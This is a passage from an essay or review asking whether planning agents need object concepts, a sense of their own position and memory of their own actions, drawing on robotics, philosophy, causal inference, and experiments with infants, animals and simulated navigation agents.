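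However, the agents in these simulations moved at random rather than planning, and a separate analysis found the groups afterwards. Laflaquière and Hemion say that their grouping step serves mainly to visualise the result, because the agent's knowledge consists of the transition probabilities. The simulations also had a good deal built in: a drive to predict, a world that changes more slowly than the agent moves, a motor system in which the same command always shifts the sensor by the same distance, and, in Laflaquière and Hemion's version, the number of groups to look for.

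The groups also don't amount to lasting objects. Le Hir and colleagues' method failed with five or more objects in the small grid, because the objects kept covering one another. It merged two objects that always moved together, which is reasonable, but it also merged two identical objects that moved separately. An agent like this would treat identical keys in two drawers as one thing. It can recognise a pattern in any location, but object permanence requires keeping track of a particular thing in a particular place. Le Hir and colleagues suggest that adding a memory and a notion of position might fix this.

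### Planners that could do without objects

Brooks, the roboticist whom Richens and colleagues argue against, took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He thought a robot should use the world as its own model, looking again instead of consulting an internal description. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from offices. One process drove it towards table-shaped things and another turned it towards can-shaped things. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, even if a person had placed the can there.

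Herbert didn't need object concepts because its sensors could detect whatever mattered for its next move, and because it could collect any can. A robot that has to fetch a particular key from a closed drawer has neither advantage. It could still follow Brooks's advice by opening every drawer, which takes more time but doesn't require it to remember where the key is. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that are competent at many goals, so it doesn't count against the Herbert example.

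A planner can also have a learned model that leaves most of the world out. MuZero searches over internal states that it learns by predicting rewards, the value of positions and which moves to choose. Nothing in its training requires those states to contain enough information to redraw the board. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of when such a model is good enough. For an action a in state s, a planner needs the quantity

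$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always agree on this quantity, averaged over the actions each policy would take.

Suppose that pulling a drawer open reveals a red cup 30 percent of the time, a blue cup 40 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, and that a robot earns a point for any cup. A model that predicts a cup 70 percent of the time is as good for planning as one that separates the colours. If a housemate starts asking for the red cup, the robot needs the 30 percent figure, which the merged model doesn't contain. Grimm and colleagues show that as the set of policies and value functions a model must support grows, fewer models are adequate for planning, until only the true one remains.

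Under value equivalence, a planner's model doesn't need to represent an object separately if no task depends on it or if it is interchangeable with another. A household robot that gets requests for ten different things has to keep information about all ten. But the principle concerns which information the model keeps, not its format, so a flat table of the things' possible arrangements would satisfy it.

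An agent can also keep its model small by including only the actions that a situation affords, meaning those that can do there what the agent intends. For example, a situation affords picking up a block when the gripper is next to it but not when the gripper is across the room. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of Richens and colleagues' theorem for this case. If an agent is very likely to do well on each long task built from afforded actions, an outsider can use its policy to recover approximate transition probabilities for those actions, though the agent may know nothing about the others.

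Considering only the afforded actions can greatly shorten a search. If 40 actions are possible at each step, only four are afforded, and a single sequence of five actions solves the task, blind search takes about 102 million attempts on average with the full set and 1,024 with the afforded ones. But if the smaller set leaves out a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues deal with this by giving the other actions a small probability, which their method adjusts to the task.

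One experiment tested the idea on a simulated table where a robot arm had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of actions, and in the partial-model condition it first proposed which actions were afforded. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated searches, the planner with the full model never found a reward. The planner with the partial model found one after an average of 2.75 searches and finished in five steps. These results come from only four runs.

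This experiment is weak evidence against object concepts, because its designers built objects into the task. The states described blocks, and the prompts included the rule that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it. An agent could do without object concepts by directly detecting that something graspable is in front of it, as Herbert's hand did. But if a key is in a closed drawer, what the agent can get by opening it depends on what is inside, so the agent again needs information about something it can't see.

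### One's own path through the world

Philosophers in a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant argue that a subject can't have the idea of lasting objects without some awareness of itself. Kant compared looking over a house with watching a ship go downstream. In both cases the perceptions come one after another. The viewer could have started at the house's roof or at the ground, so the order of those perceptions reflects how the viewer looked, while the ship's movement determines the order in which the viewer sees its positions. A subject that experiences a world of objects has to be able to tell these cases apart.

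P. F. Strawson reworked the argument in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966). He argued that to experience something as objective, a subject must allow that how it is may differ from how it currently seems. The subject must then be able to distinguish the order of its experiences from the order of events in the world. This is possible only if its experiences form a single route through the world, among many that someone could have taken. A subject that can make this distinction has what it needs to think of the experiences as its own.

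Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), made the argument more explicitly spatial. What a subject perceives depends both on where it is and on what is there. If the key still exists but the subject can't see it, that may be because the subject is in the hallway. Conversely, the subject works out where it is from the things it recognises. On this view, a subject acquires the idea of a stable world together with the idea of its own changing position in it.

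Strawson and Evans were writing about thinkers with concepts, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to robots, but their argument has a clear counterpart in robotics. If a robot measures its distance to a table as three metres and then as two, either the robot or the table has moved a metre closer. The two readings alone aren't enough to determine which. Programs that build a map while estimating the robot's position on it constantly have to solve this problem, and they do so by combining the robot's movements with sightings of many landmarks.

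Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, simulated a very simple case in which an agent turned a sensor that measured the distance to a wall, and the wall sometimes moved. The algorithm grouped the readings with the motor positions at which the agent took them, and the groups matched the wall's 15 positions, apart from some ambiguous cases. Within a group, the agent could predict the effects of its movements. No motor command could cause a jump from one group to another, so the agent could classify such a change as external. The method works only if the wall moves less often than the sensor. If the wall never moves, the agent has no reason to posit an environment.

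Le Hir and colleagues' agent found object-like patterns without any notion of its own position, but it failed to tell identical objects apart. The first result might seem to count against Evans, but the second is what one would expect if he is right that thinking about particular things requires places for them and for oneself. The two simulations fit his philosophical thesis, but they are weak evidence for it.

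Even if the thesis is true, it establishes only a limited self-awareness. The argument supports keeping track of one's position, and perhaps of where one has been, but it doesn't show that an agent must remember its actions or represent that it performed them. For example, a robot that a housemate carries from room to room has a path that its own actions didn't produce.

### An agent that need not represent itself

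Tracking position may not require a representation of oneself either. Suppose the robot's only record of the key is "three metres ahead". It drives forward one metre and changes the record to "two metres ahead". The record gives the key's position relative to the robot, but it has no entry for the robot.

John Perry described this possibility in *Thought without Representation* (1986). He imagined the people of Z-land, who never travel or have contact with other places. When they say that it is raining, they mean in Z-land, but nothing in their words or thoughts stands for Z-land, and nothing needs to, because the place is always the same. Perry argued that the self can be absent from simple perception and action in the same way. When the robot's planner selects "open the left drawer", the command goes to the only motors the planner is connected to, so the planner doesn't have to specify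 who should open the drawer.

An agent needs to represent itself when it gets information about itself in the way it gets information about others, just as the Z-landers would need a name for Z-land once they began hearing about the weather elsewhere. *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (Van Leeuwen, 2012) gives the example of a man at an airport who hears an announcement calling John Perry to a gate and walks to the counter. To act on the announcement, he must believe that he is John Perry, not just believe something about a person who happens to be him. If two identical robots receive the message "unit 7, go to the kitchen", each needs a link between the name and its own motors.

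That link can be missing without impairing ordinary action. Perry (2023) describes Elwood, a hungry man with amnesia who still knows whose mouth the food has to go into and whose hands will move when he decides to eat.

In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999) think that planning requires somewhat more than Perry suggests. They distinguish cued representations, which are prompted by something in the current situation, from detached ones, which don't depend on that situation. A cat needs only a cued representation to expect a mouse to come out from behind a curtain, so they count this kind of object permanence as cued. A planner needs detached representations of a goal and of actions that would lead to it, and it must connect them to its present situation. For example, a rat with a map of a maze can't plan a route unless the map includes the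 rat's current location.

Brinck and Gärdenfors call this indexical self-awareness, and they think it requires telling oneself apart from the rest of the world. They think an agent can usually plan without viewing itself from outside, as one object among others, but must do so when it plans for a team to which it belongs. An agent that plans for its future needs, such as a person storing food while full, must also represent needs it doesn't currently have.

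The difference from Perry is smaller than it looks. A "you are here" mark on the rat's map meets the requirement about location, and Perry could accept the mark while denying that it represents the rat as such. Brinck and Gärdenfors also claim that agency requires a minimal grasp of oneself as a cause, but they give little argument for this, and Herbert collected cans without such a grasp. Perry's view seems right for a lone robot with one body and one set of goals.

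### Why one's own actions are not evidence

An agent that learns from others has a further reason to distinguish its own actions from theirs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens the right box. A program learns to predict the expert's choices and what the expert finds, but is not told where the prize is. If it observes the expert choosing box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there.

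Now the program has to choose for itself. Since the expert chose each box half of the time, it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still 1/2. The same would have happened with box 2 if it had picked that. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of mistake a self-delusion.

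The remedy is to treat one's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which means that the agent set the action itself and did not merely observe it. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

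The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. That factor is informative only if whoever chose the action had access to θ.

Another example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the program pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If it treats the pull as evidence, the probability rises to 33 percent, because the expert's apparent choice of arm 3 outweighs the failure.

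Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Among the programs that treated their pulls as evidence, one pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds although that arm paid out only five times, one settled mostly on another wrong arm, and one found the best arm. All three that treated their pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Robot policies that learn by imitation can also get stuck repeating their last action.

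A planner can avoid this mistake without representing itself. Kaelbling and colleagues' formula for updating beliefs has no term for the probability of choosing an action, so the agent's actions already count as interventions. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is standard in control and reinforcement learning, where the designer feeds in actions separately from observations. The mistake arises when a program learns a single model of sequences in which actions and observations look alike. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol as different depending on whether the program produced it or it came from outside, which amounts to marking who produced it.

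An agent can't work out what to infer from the mark alone. If the robot opens the left drawer in search of the key, its choice is no evidence that the key is there, but if it puts the key in that drawer, the key is there because of what it did. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about the boxes, noting that the chooser would be right to be certain if the choice came first and determined the contents. The agent therefore also needs to know what its actions can cause.

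Training can sometimes replace the mark. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions eliminates self-delusions, and they found improvements in small networks that played simple games. They also describe a related mistake about future actions. In one game, an agent picks a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever the agent picks next, and any other sequence loses.

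Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model that imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond. It chooses as if a random player were going to make its later moves. Repeatedly retraining it on its own winning games raises the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. The model comes to predict its own future play correctly without a symbol for itself.

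### When a planner gains from marking its own actions

A robot and a housemate might share a log of their actions. The key to a safe is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and the log contains the line "locked the left drawer". The housemate always locks the drawer that holds the key, while the robot doesn't know where the key is and locks one at random. If the housemate wrote the line, the key is certainly in the left drawer. If the robot wrote it, the probability is 50 percent. If each writes half of the lines and the log doesn't record who wrote each one, the best estimate is 75 percent.

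Suppose the robot earns one point for finding the key. It can either try the left drawer once or ask the housemate, which always works but loses it 0.2 points for the interruption. If the log records who wrote each line, the robot tries the drawer when the housemate wrote the line and asks when it wrote the line itself, for an average of 0.9 points. Without that record, it always asks and gets 0.8. If the penalty for asking is 0.6 points, the robot should try the left drawer whoever wrote the line, so recording the author doesn't raise its score.

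The mark therefore helps the planner infer a hidden fact only if several conditions all hold. Other agents must act in the same world on information that the planner lacks, and their actions must look like its own in whatever record it uses. The planner must need that record later, for example because it didn't update an accurate belief when the actions happened. Its observations must leave the hidden fact uncertain, and its choice of action must depend on that fact. A mark can also help if the consequences of an act depend on who performed it, as with the robot whose gripper drops things.

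Forgetting complicates this. Suppose the robot saw the safe key in a drawer, locked the drawer because of it, and then forgot seeing the key. The log entry for its own action is now as informative as one for the housemate's. An agent can safely ignore its past choices as evidence only if it still has the information it based them on. A robot with an imperfect memory would therefore do better to record its reasons for acting as well as the fact that it was the one who acted.

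## Evidence from infants and animals

Human children develop all three capacities, and some other animals have at least object permanence and some memory of their own actions. If an individual gains these capacities by acting and planning, it should show them only after it has begun to act on things, and an animal that can watch but not act should lack them. Psychologists and biologists have tested parts of both predictions, though much more thoroughly for object concepts than for memory of one's own actions.

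### Piaget's search tasks

Piaget thought that infants build the concept of a lasting object through their own actions. In his view, a newborn has fleeting impressions and doesn't treat things as separate from what it is doing with them. The child comes to treat things as existing on their own by grasping, dropping and uncovering them over about two years.

Piaget's evidence came largely from watching how infants search for hidden objects. When he hid toys from his own children at six and a half to nine months, they looked for a toy that was still partly visible but not for one that he had covered completely. *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) reports that later researchers found the same pattern, and that infants start to retrieve fully hidden objects at about eight months.

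Infants make a mistake known as the A-not-B error. An infant who has found a toy at place A watches someone hide it at place B, then reaches for A again. Piaget thought the infant still connected the toy with the action that recovered it before. But infants also make the error after merely seeing the toy hidden and revealed at A, and they sometimes look at B while reaching for A. Infants younger than seven and a half months make the error after a delay of less than two seconds, while one-year-olds can wait more than ten seconds and still reach correctly. This pattern is easier to explain by fading memory than by a missing object concept.

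### Expectations before search

An infant could know that a toy is under a cloth and still fail to get it, because the infant has to lift the cloth first. Looking-time studies avoid this problem because the infant only has to watch. Experimenters show one event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, a process psychologists call habituation, and then measure how long the infant looks at each of two new events.

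In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) habituated infants to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. They then put a box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In one test event the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it passed through the space where the box should have been. Infants looked reliably longer at the second, impossible event, although they had already lost interest in the full swing. The researchers concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there and to stop the screen.

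Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, found the same effect at four and a half months. At three and a half months, only the infants who habituated quickly showed it.

If these infants did expect the box to persist, they can't have learned this by planning, because they were too young to plan. Munakata and colleagues quote the psychologist Adele Diamond's view that infants of four or five months can't yet organise a sequence in which one action is the means to another, and that they can at about seven and a half to eight months. The studies don't rule out that simpler actions played a role, since an infant of three and a half months has been moving its eyes, head and hands since birth.

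Young infants have also spent hundreds of waking hours watching things disappear and come back. Spelke (1998) wrote that infant studies had not yet ruled out any position on how much experience with objects shapes infants' capacity to represent them, from entirely to not at all. Spelke (1990) concluded that young infants perceive unitary, bounded and persisting bodies by analysing how surfaces are arranged and move, not by looking for the simplest or most regular pattern. This fits the economy argument, in which objects are useful units because they move as wholes.

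### What looking time measures

Critics doubt that longer looking shows any knowledge of a hidden object. In the drawbridge experiment, the impossible event also contains more movement, and infants who are not yet bored with a display may prefer it because it is familiar. The familiarity explanation does not fit Baillargeon's youngest group well, because the preference should have been strongest in the infants who were slow to habituate. More generally, infants in some experiments looked less at events that violated permanence, and results are harder to interpret if either more or less looking can count as a reaction to a violation.

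Meltzoff and Moore (1998) describe two explanations for why infants' looking responds to hidden objects several months before infants search for them. Either infants know about hidden objects but have trouble using that knowledge to guide action, or looking time reflects some simpler process. Meltzoff and Moore note that supporters of the first explanation had not yet explained well why infants have this trouble.

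Munakata and colleagues tested one popular explanation, that infants know where a hidden toy is but can't carry out the steps needed to get it. They taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. During the test, they put either a transparent or an opaque screen between the infant and the toy, and the steps for getting it were the same with both. To check that infants weren't just pulling for fun, they ran as many trials without a toy as with one.

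With the transparent screen, infants made on average 2.75 more retrievals in seven trials when there was a toy than when there wasn't. With the opaque screen, the difference was only 0.67. In two more experiments, infants pushed a button that made the toy slide down to them. The differences were 0.92 and 1.75 with the transparent screen but close to zero with the opaque one. With the opaque screen in the last experiment, infants pushed the button about half the time whether or not there was a toy behind it, so they weren't just unwilling to act. Each experiment had only 12 infants, and another 28 dropped out because they didn't learn the action or didn't meet the other training criteria. Still, the results make it unlikely that difficulty with the steps is the whole explanation.

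An alternative explanation is that memory for a hidden object varies in strength. A weak memory may be enough to make an infant look longer when something unexpected happens, but not enough to make the infant reach, especially when a cover is visible where the toy used to be. This would explain why infants reach for objects in the dark at about five months, well before they reach for covered ones. In the dark, nothing they see suggests that the toy has gone.

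To show how such a memory could develop, Munakata and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal activity back in along with each new input. Its input was a simple scene in which a barrier moved in front of a ball and later moved away. At each step, the network predicted the next input and learned from its errors. It gradually learned to predict that a ball would reappear if the barrier had hidden one, and its predictions were weaker after longer occlusions. The network never acted on anything and was never given the location of a hidden ball, though its input did have separate units for ball and barrier. In this toy case, prediction alone was enough to produce a memory for a hidden object. Researchers have since pursued this idea by applying looking-time methods to video models.

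A later finding counts against the proposal that young infants' memories are weak. Five-month-olds succeeded in a looking-time task that required them to relate a visible object to a hidden one, although they had never seen the two together and waited three or four minutes before the test. A memory that lasts for minutes is not weak in any obvious sense. It could still be too weak to control a reach, but supporters of the proposal would then need to measure its strength without relying on whether the infant reaches.

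The behavioural definition of object permanence is hard to apply because the same seven-month-old can behave as though a toy continues to exist in a test of looking but not in a test of reaching. A robot might also pass one kind of test and fail another.

### Kittens that could see but not steer

Infants start moving at birth, so researchers can't observe how they would develop if they only watched. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein came close to creating this condition with ten pairs of kittens that otherwise lived mostly in the dark. They put each pair in a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements drove bars and chains that carried the other kitten in a small gondola. Both kittens got nearly the same changing view, but only the walking kitten's movements produced it.

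The active kittens began to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface, to avoid the deep side of a glass-covered drop, and to blink at an approaching object. The carried kittens did not do these things reliably. Their pupils responded to light and they could follow a moving object, so their eyes were working. After two days of freedom in a lit room, the carried kittens behaved normally.

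In Held and Hein's experiment, the active and carried kittens differed in their use of vision to guide or protect their bodies. This doesn't prove that perception requires action, though people often cite it as proof. The results are also not evidence about object permanence, because nothing was hidden from the kittens. The active kittens had nothing to plan for either, since they were walking around a bare drum. The carried kittens may have learned that what they saw had nothing to do with what they did, and so stopped responding to it. The experiment does support a narrower claim, similar to what Le Hir and colleagues found in simulation, that an agent can learn things from its changing view and its own movements together that it doesn't learn from the view alone.

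### Chicks in a world without object permanence

A controlled-rearing experiment fixes everything an animal sees from the start of its life. Newborn chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and need no caregiver, as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains. Chicks also imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life, which gives them a reason to look for it when it disappears. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, each chick lived with a red cylinder hung at about eye level.

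*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes a direct test of whether experience produces object permanence. The researchers raised some chicks with natural events, in which hidden objects continued to exist, and others in an artificial world where they did not. The second group saw thousands of violations and no normal events. In tests, both groups behaved as if hidden objects persisted. The researchers conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence.

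This result is strong evidence against the claim that chicks have to learn object permanence by acting on hidden things. If the claim were true, chicks in the artificial world would have either no object permanence or some expectation that fits the violations. The chicks' rigidity also counts against the idea that they plan with a world model built from experience, because such a planner would have learned how things worked in the world it lived in and searched accordingly.

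Human infants are much less mature at birth than chicks are at hatching, so their development might depend more on experience. Even for chicks, an origin before hatching leaves open how object permanence first arose. Allen and Bickhard (2013), who argue that action is the basis of cognition, object that neither theories of innate knowledge nor their usual rivals explain how new knowledge arises. Natural selection is the obvious candidate explanation. The ancestors of chickens had to find food, parents and shelter that were often out of sight, and those that gave up on hidden things presumably left fewer descendants. The need to act on unseen objects could therefore have produced object permanence over many generations, even if it does not do so within a single chick's lifetime.

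A newly initialised robot controller has no such ancestry, so it must acquire in training, or get from its designers, what evolution may have given the chick. The chick results therefore can't show whether training on hidden-object tasks would lead a robot to object permanence. They also don't show that the chicks' ancestors evolved object permanence because they needed to plan, since an animal that just keeps heading for the place where something vanished would often do well enough.

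### Telling one's own movement from the world's

When a person looks from one side of a room to the other, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, but the room appears to stay still. If the person gently presses on the side of one eye instead, the room seems to jump. The standard explanation is that the brain copies the command it sends to the eye muscles, uses this "efference copy" to predict how the image will change, and cancels the predicted change. A finger moves the eye without that command, so the brain doesn't predict the change or cancel it.

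Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who introduced the term in 1950, studied the same problem in a fly inside a striped drum. If the drum turns, the fly turns with it. When the fly turns by itself, the stripes also move across its eyes, but it doesn't try to correct for this. To test whether the fly simply ignores what it sees while it is moving, they rotated its head by 180 degrees and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which the stripes crossed its eyes. This should have made no difference if the fly was ignoring vision, but it went round in small circles. The circling makes sense if the fly combines what it sees with what its own command should produce. Normally the two cancel, but when one is reversed they add together and the error grows.

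An efference copy gives an animal a basic form of authorship, since it separates changes the animal caused from changes it didn't. The prediction comes from a forward model, which robots can also learn. But this separation applies only to what is happening now. To cancel the motion of the stripes, the fly needs the command it has just sent, which it can then discard. An animal could therefore always tell its own movements from outside events without remembering any of those movements an hour later.

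### Asking dolphins to do it again

Researchers can train animals to show what they have just done. In the 1970s, rats learned to press one of four levers depending on whether they had been washing their faces, walking, rearing up or keeping still. Mercado, Murray and colleagues point out in *Memory for recent actions in the bottlenosed dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)* (1998) that animals in some such experiments might have been responding to a bodily after-effect of the behaviour. In their own experiment, they taught two dolphins, Elele and Hiapo, a gesture that meant "repeat what you just did".

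Two dolphins, Elele and Hiapo, were tested on repeating the behaviour they had just performed, using 32 behaviours such as leaping over an object or swimming in a circle belly up. Elele repeated correctly in 114 of 127 trials (90 percent) and Hiapo in 62 of 109 (57 percent). The researchers assumed that guessing would be right one time in eight. In half of all trials, the trainer asked for a specific behaviour instead of a repetition, and Elele got 98 percent of those right, so she wasn't repeating out of habit. To avoid giving hints, the trainer wore opaque goggles and didn't learn the second command until the dolphin had finished the first behaviour.

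A dolphin told to repeat its last behaviour could succeed by remembering the trainer's gesture rather than its own action. Two results make this unlikely for Elele. She repeated three of four behaviours that she had chosen herself in response to a gesture meaning roughly "do anything". She had also never been given the repeat gesture twice in a row, but when the trainer did this, she performed the original behaviour a third time in all 16 trials. Both dolphins also repeated newly learned behaviours that they had never been asked to repeat before, Elele in 11 of 14 trials and Hiapo in 8 of 16.

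The dolphins could sometimes repeat an action without remembering it. In one behaviour they threw a ball and caught it in their mouths, and they soon began to hold on to the ball as they swam back to the trainer. Like a robot that leaves a drawer slightly open, they could then act correctly without using memory. Mercado and colleagues think that posture can't explain the more complicated repetitions, such as a leap on the back with mouth open and fins waving. The experiment had no controlled delay, only the time it took to swim back and receive the next command, so it shows a detailed memory of recent actions that may last only seconds. Mercado, Uyeyama and Pack (1999), in *Memory for action events in the bottlenosed dolphin*, found that such memories include objects, locations or instructions as well as movements.

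### Dogs that did not expect the question

The dolphins knew that a repeat command might come, so they could prepare for it. A household robot closing a drawer usually has no warning that someone will ask about the key. Fugazza, Pongrácz and colleagues (2020), in *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs*, designed a test closer to the robot's situation. They used six actions to train ten pet dogs to repeat an action at the command "Repeat!". The dogs repeated these six actions in 84 percent of trials, and they repeated other familiar actions that they had never had to repeat before in 73 percent.

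In the main tests, the owner sat at home or in another familiar place and read or typed on a phone. When the dog did something recognisable on its own, such as drinking or jumping on the sofa, the owner called it over and unexpectedly gave the command. A second version gave the dog new objects to explore. Each dog had one trial at each delay.

| Delay | Dogs that repeated a spontaneous action | Dogs that repeated an action with a new object |
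|---|---|---|
| 5–15 seconds | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 20 seconds | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 minute | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 hour | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Fugazza and colleagues excluded several simpler explanations. No dog repeated its action when the owner called it and then released it without a command, or when the owner said a meaningless word instead. In a separate test with trained actions, all ten dogs succeeded even though the owner giving the command hadn't seen what they had done. In the main tests, the dogs had chosen their own actions, so they couldn't have been recalling an order.

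The results for short delays are fairly convincing evidence that the dogs remembered their own actions. The training taught them how to report an action, but nobody told them to remember that particular drink of water. However, weeks of practice with "Repeat!" may have taught them to keep track of their actions more than an ordinary dog does.

The one-hour results are much weaker. The dogs that got no command were released straight away, when a dog that has just drunk has little reason to drink again. An hour later, it might drink again without a command. The fall in performance is also ambiguous. Fugazza and colleagues think it reflects the decay typical of episodic memory, which is memory of particular events in one's life. *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* suggests that the command may become less clear as the delay grows. This seems plausible,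 because the dogs spent the hour in a crate, so their most recent actions before the command were resting there and walking back.

Location also mattered, as none of the four dogs given the command in a different location after 20 seconds repeated the action. The original location may have helped dogs recall the event, as it often does in people, or the command may have prompted whatever action they associated with that location.

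*Memory for own actions in parrots* lists evidence that dolphins, primates and pinnipeds (the group that includes seals) also remember their own actions, and mentions speculation that this ability evolved early in mammals. If so, a dog's memory for its actions, like a chick's object permanence, may depend on something that evolution supplied and a robot would have to acquire.

### Whose action the dog remembers

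Fugazza and colleagues regard memory of one's own actions as a building block of self-representation, but not as proof of a full concept of self. Dogs show that an animal can have some of these building blocks without others. There is no good evidence that they recognise themselves in a mirror, which human children typically do by the age of two, but they approach an opening that fits their body faster than one that is too small, which suggests that they represent their own size.

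It is harder to establish whether dogs represent an action as their own. The experiment included a "Who is acting" test, in which dogs had to repeat their own action at "Repeat!" or copy their owner's at "Do it!", and they succeeded in 88 percent of trials. But the correct response was always the most recent action, whoever had performed it. In some trials only the dog had just acted, in others only the owner had, and in the rest the dog first copied the owner and then repeated the same action. A dog would therefore have passed if it treated both commands as "do that again".

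In a better test, the dog would lie down, the owner would touch a cone, and the owner would then say either "Repeat!" or "Do it!" A dog that lay down at "Repeat!" and touched the cone at "Do it!" would have kept the two actions separate in memory. It might still only be distinguishing an action it felt from one it saw.

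## Experiments with agents trained in simulation

When researchers train an agent in simulation, they choose its body, senses and experiences. They can also copy its memory into another agent to find out what the memory contains, which nobody can do with dogs. Most of the agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes so that it earns more. If having to act on things out of view leads agents to develop any of the three capacities, researchers have a good chance of seeing it in these experiments.

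### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents in simulated copies of real houses to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. The agents had no sight, hearing or touch. At each step they received the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, a signal of whether they were close to the goal, and the action they had just taken. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. They could discover a wall only by walking into it.

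The network was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network with a general-purpose memory that it updates at every step. The designers gave it no map and no training target involving maps. It received a reward for getting closer to the goal, a bonus for stopping within 20 centimetres of it, and a small penalty for each step.

After about two billion steps of training, the agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of trials in houses new to them. They scored 62.9 percent on a measure that combines success with directness, where 100 percent means always succeeding by the shortest path. An agent with a depth camera scored 83 percent on the same measure. A hand-written program that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way scored 46 percent, even with outside help choosing which way to turn at each wall.

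Agents needed general skills only because the houses varied. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents memorized the shortest routes, so they always succeeded in that house but never in a new one.

To find out how far back the ordinary agents' memory reached, the researchers limited it to the most recent observations. With only the current observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Because the researchers changed the memory directly, the experiment shows that the agents used the old information. It may exaggerate how much they needed, because they hadn't trained with a shortened memory. Agents that trained with a limit from the start did better at the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the most the researchers could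 feasibly test, they did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

The agents had no collision sensor, yet a probe could decode from their memory whether the last action had led to a collision, with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96 percent accuracy. The activity of those ten units formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for forward moves without a collision, and two for turns. To register a collision, the network had to combine its attempt to move forward with an unusual change in position, much as von Holst and Mittelstaedt's fly combined its command with what it saw. The clusters for turns are less impressive, since the network received its last action as an input and could simply have copied it.

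### A transplanted memory

In their most informative test, Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's memory after it reached its goal into a second agent placed at the original starting point. The second agent had been trained to use such memories but had never been in the house. It scored 85 percent for directness, compared with 62.9 percent for the first agent.

The transplanted memory accounted for only about 13 points of this gain. Second agents that started with an empty memory also outperformed the first agents, perhaps partly because the researchers left out trials that the first agent had failed. Thirteen points is still a large effect, and it depended on what the first agent had learned in training. When the researchers led an untrained network along the same route and transplanted its memory, the second agent did no better than with an empty one.

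The second agents skipped the first agents' detours and sometimes crossed parts of the floor the first agents had never touched. They also benefited just as much when they had to travel from the goal back to the start. Information about the layout of the house explains both results, but a stored list of moves to repeat wouldn't explain either.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5 percent on average, compared with 12.5 percent for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. This result is weaker evidence than the transplants because the drawing network had learned what houses usually look like. If an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

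With sighted agents, the floor-plan test gave mixed results. A trained agent's memory scored 40.1 percent on the same measure of overlap, slightly below the 42.9 percent for an untrained agent, but it scored higher on a different measure of accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps develop only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can often look again, as Brooks recommended, although that doesn't show it what is inside a closed drawer.

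### A record of a path or of actions

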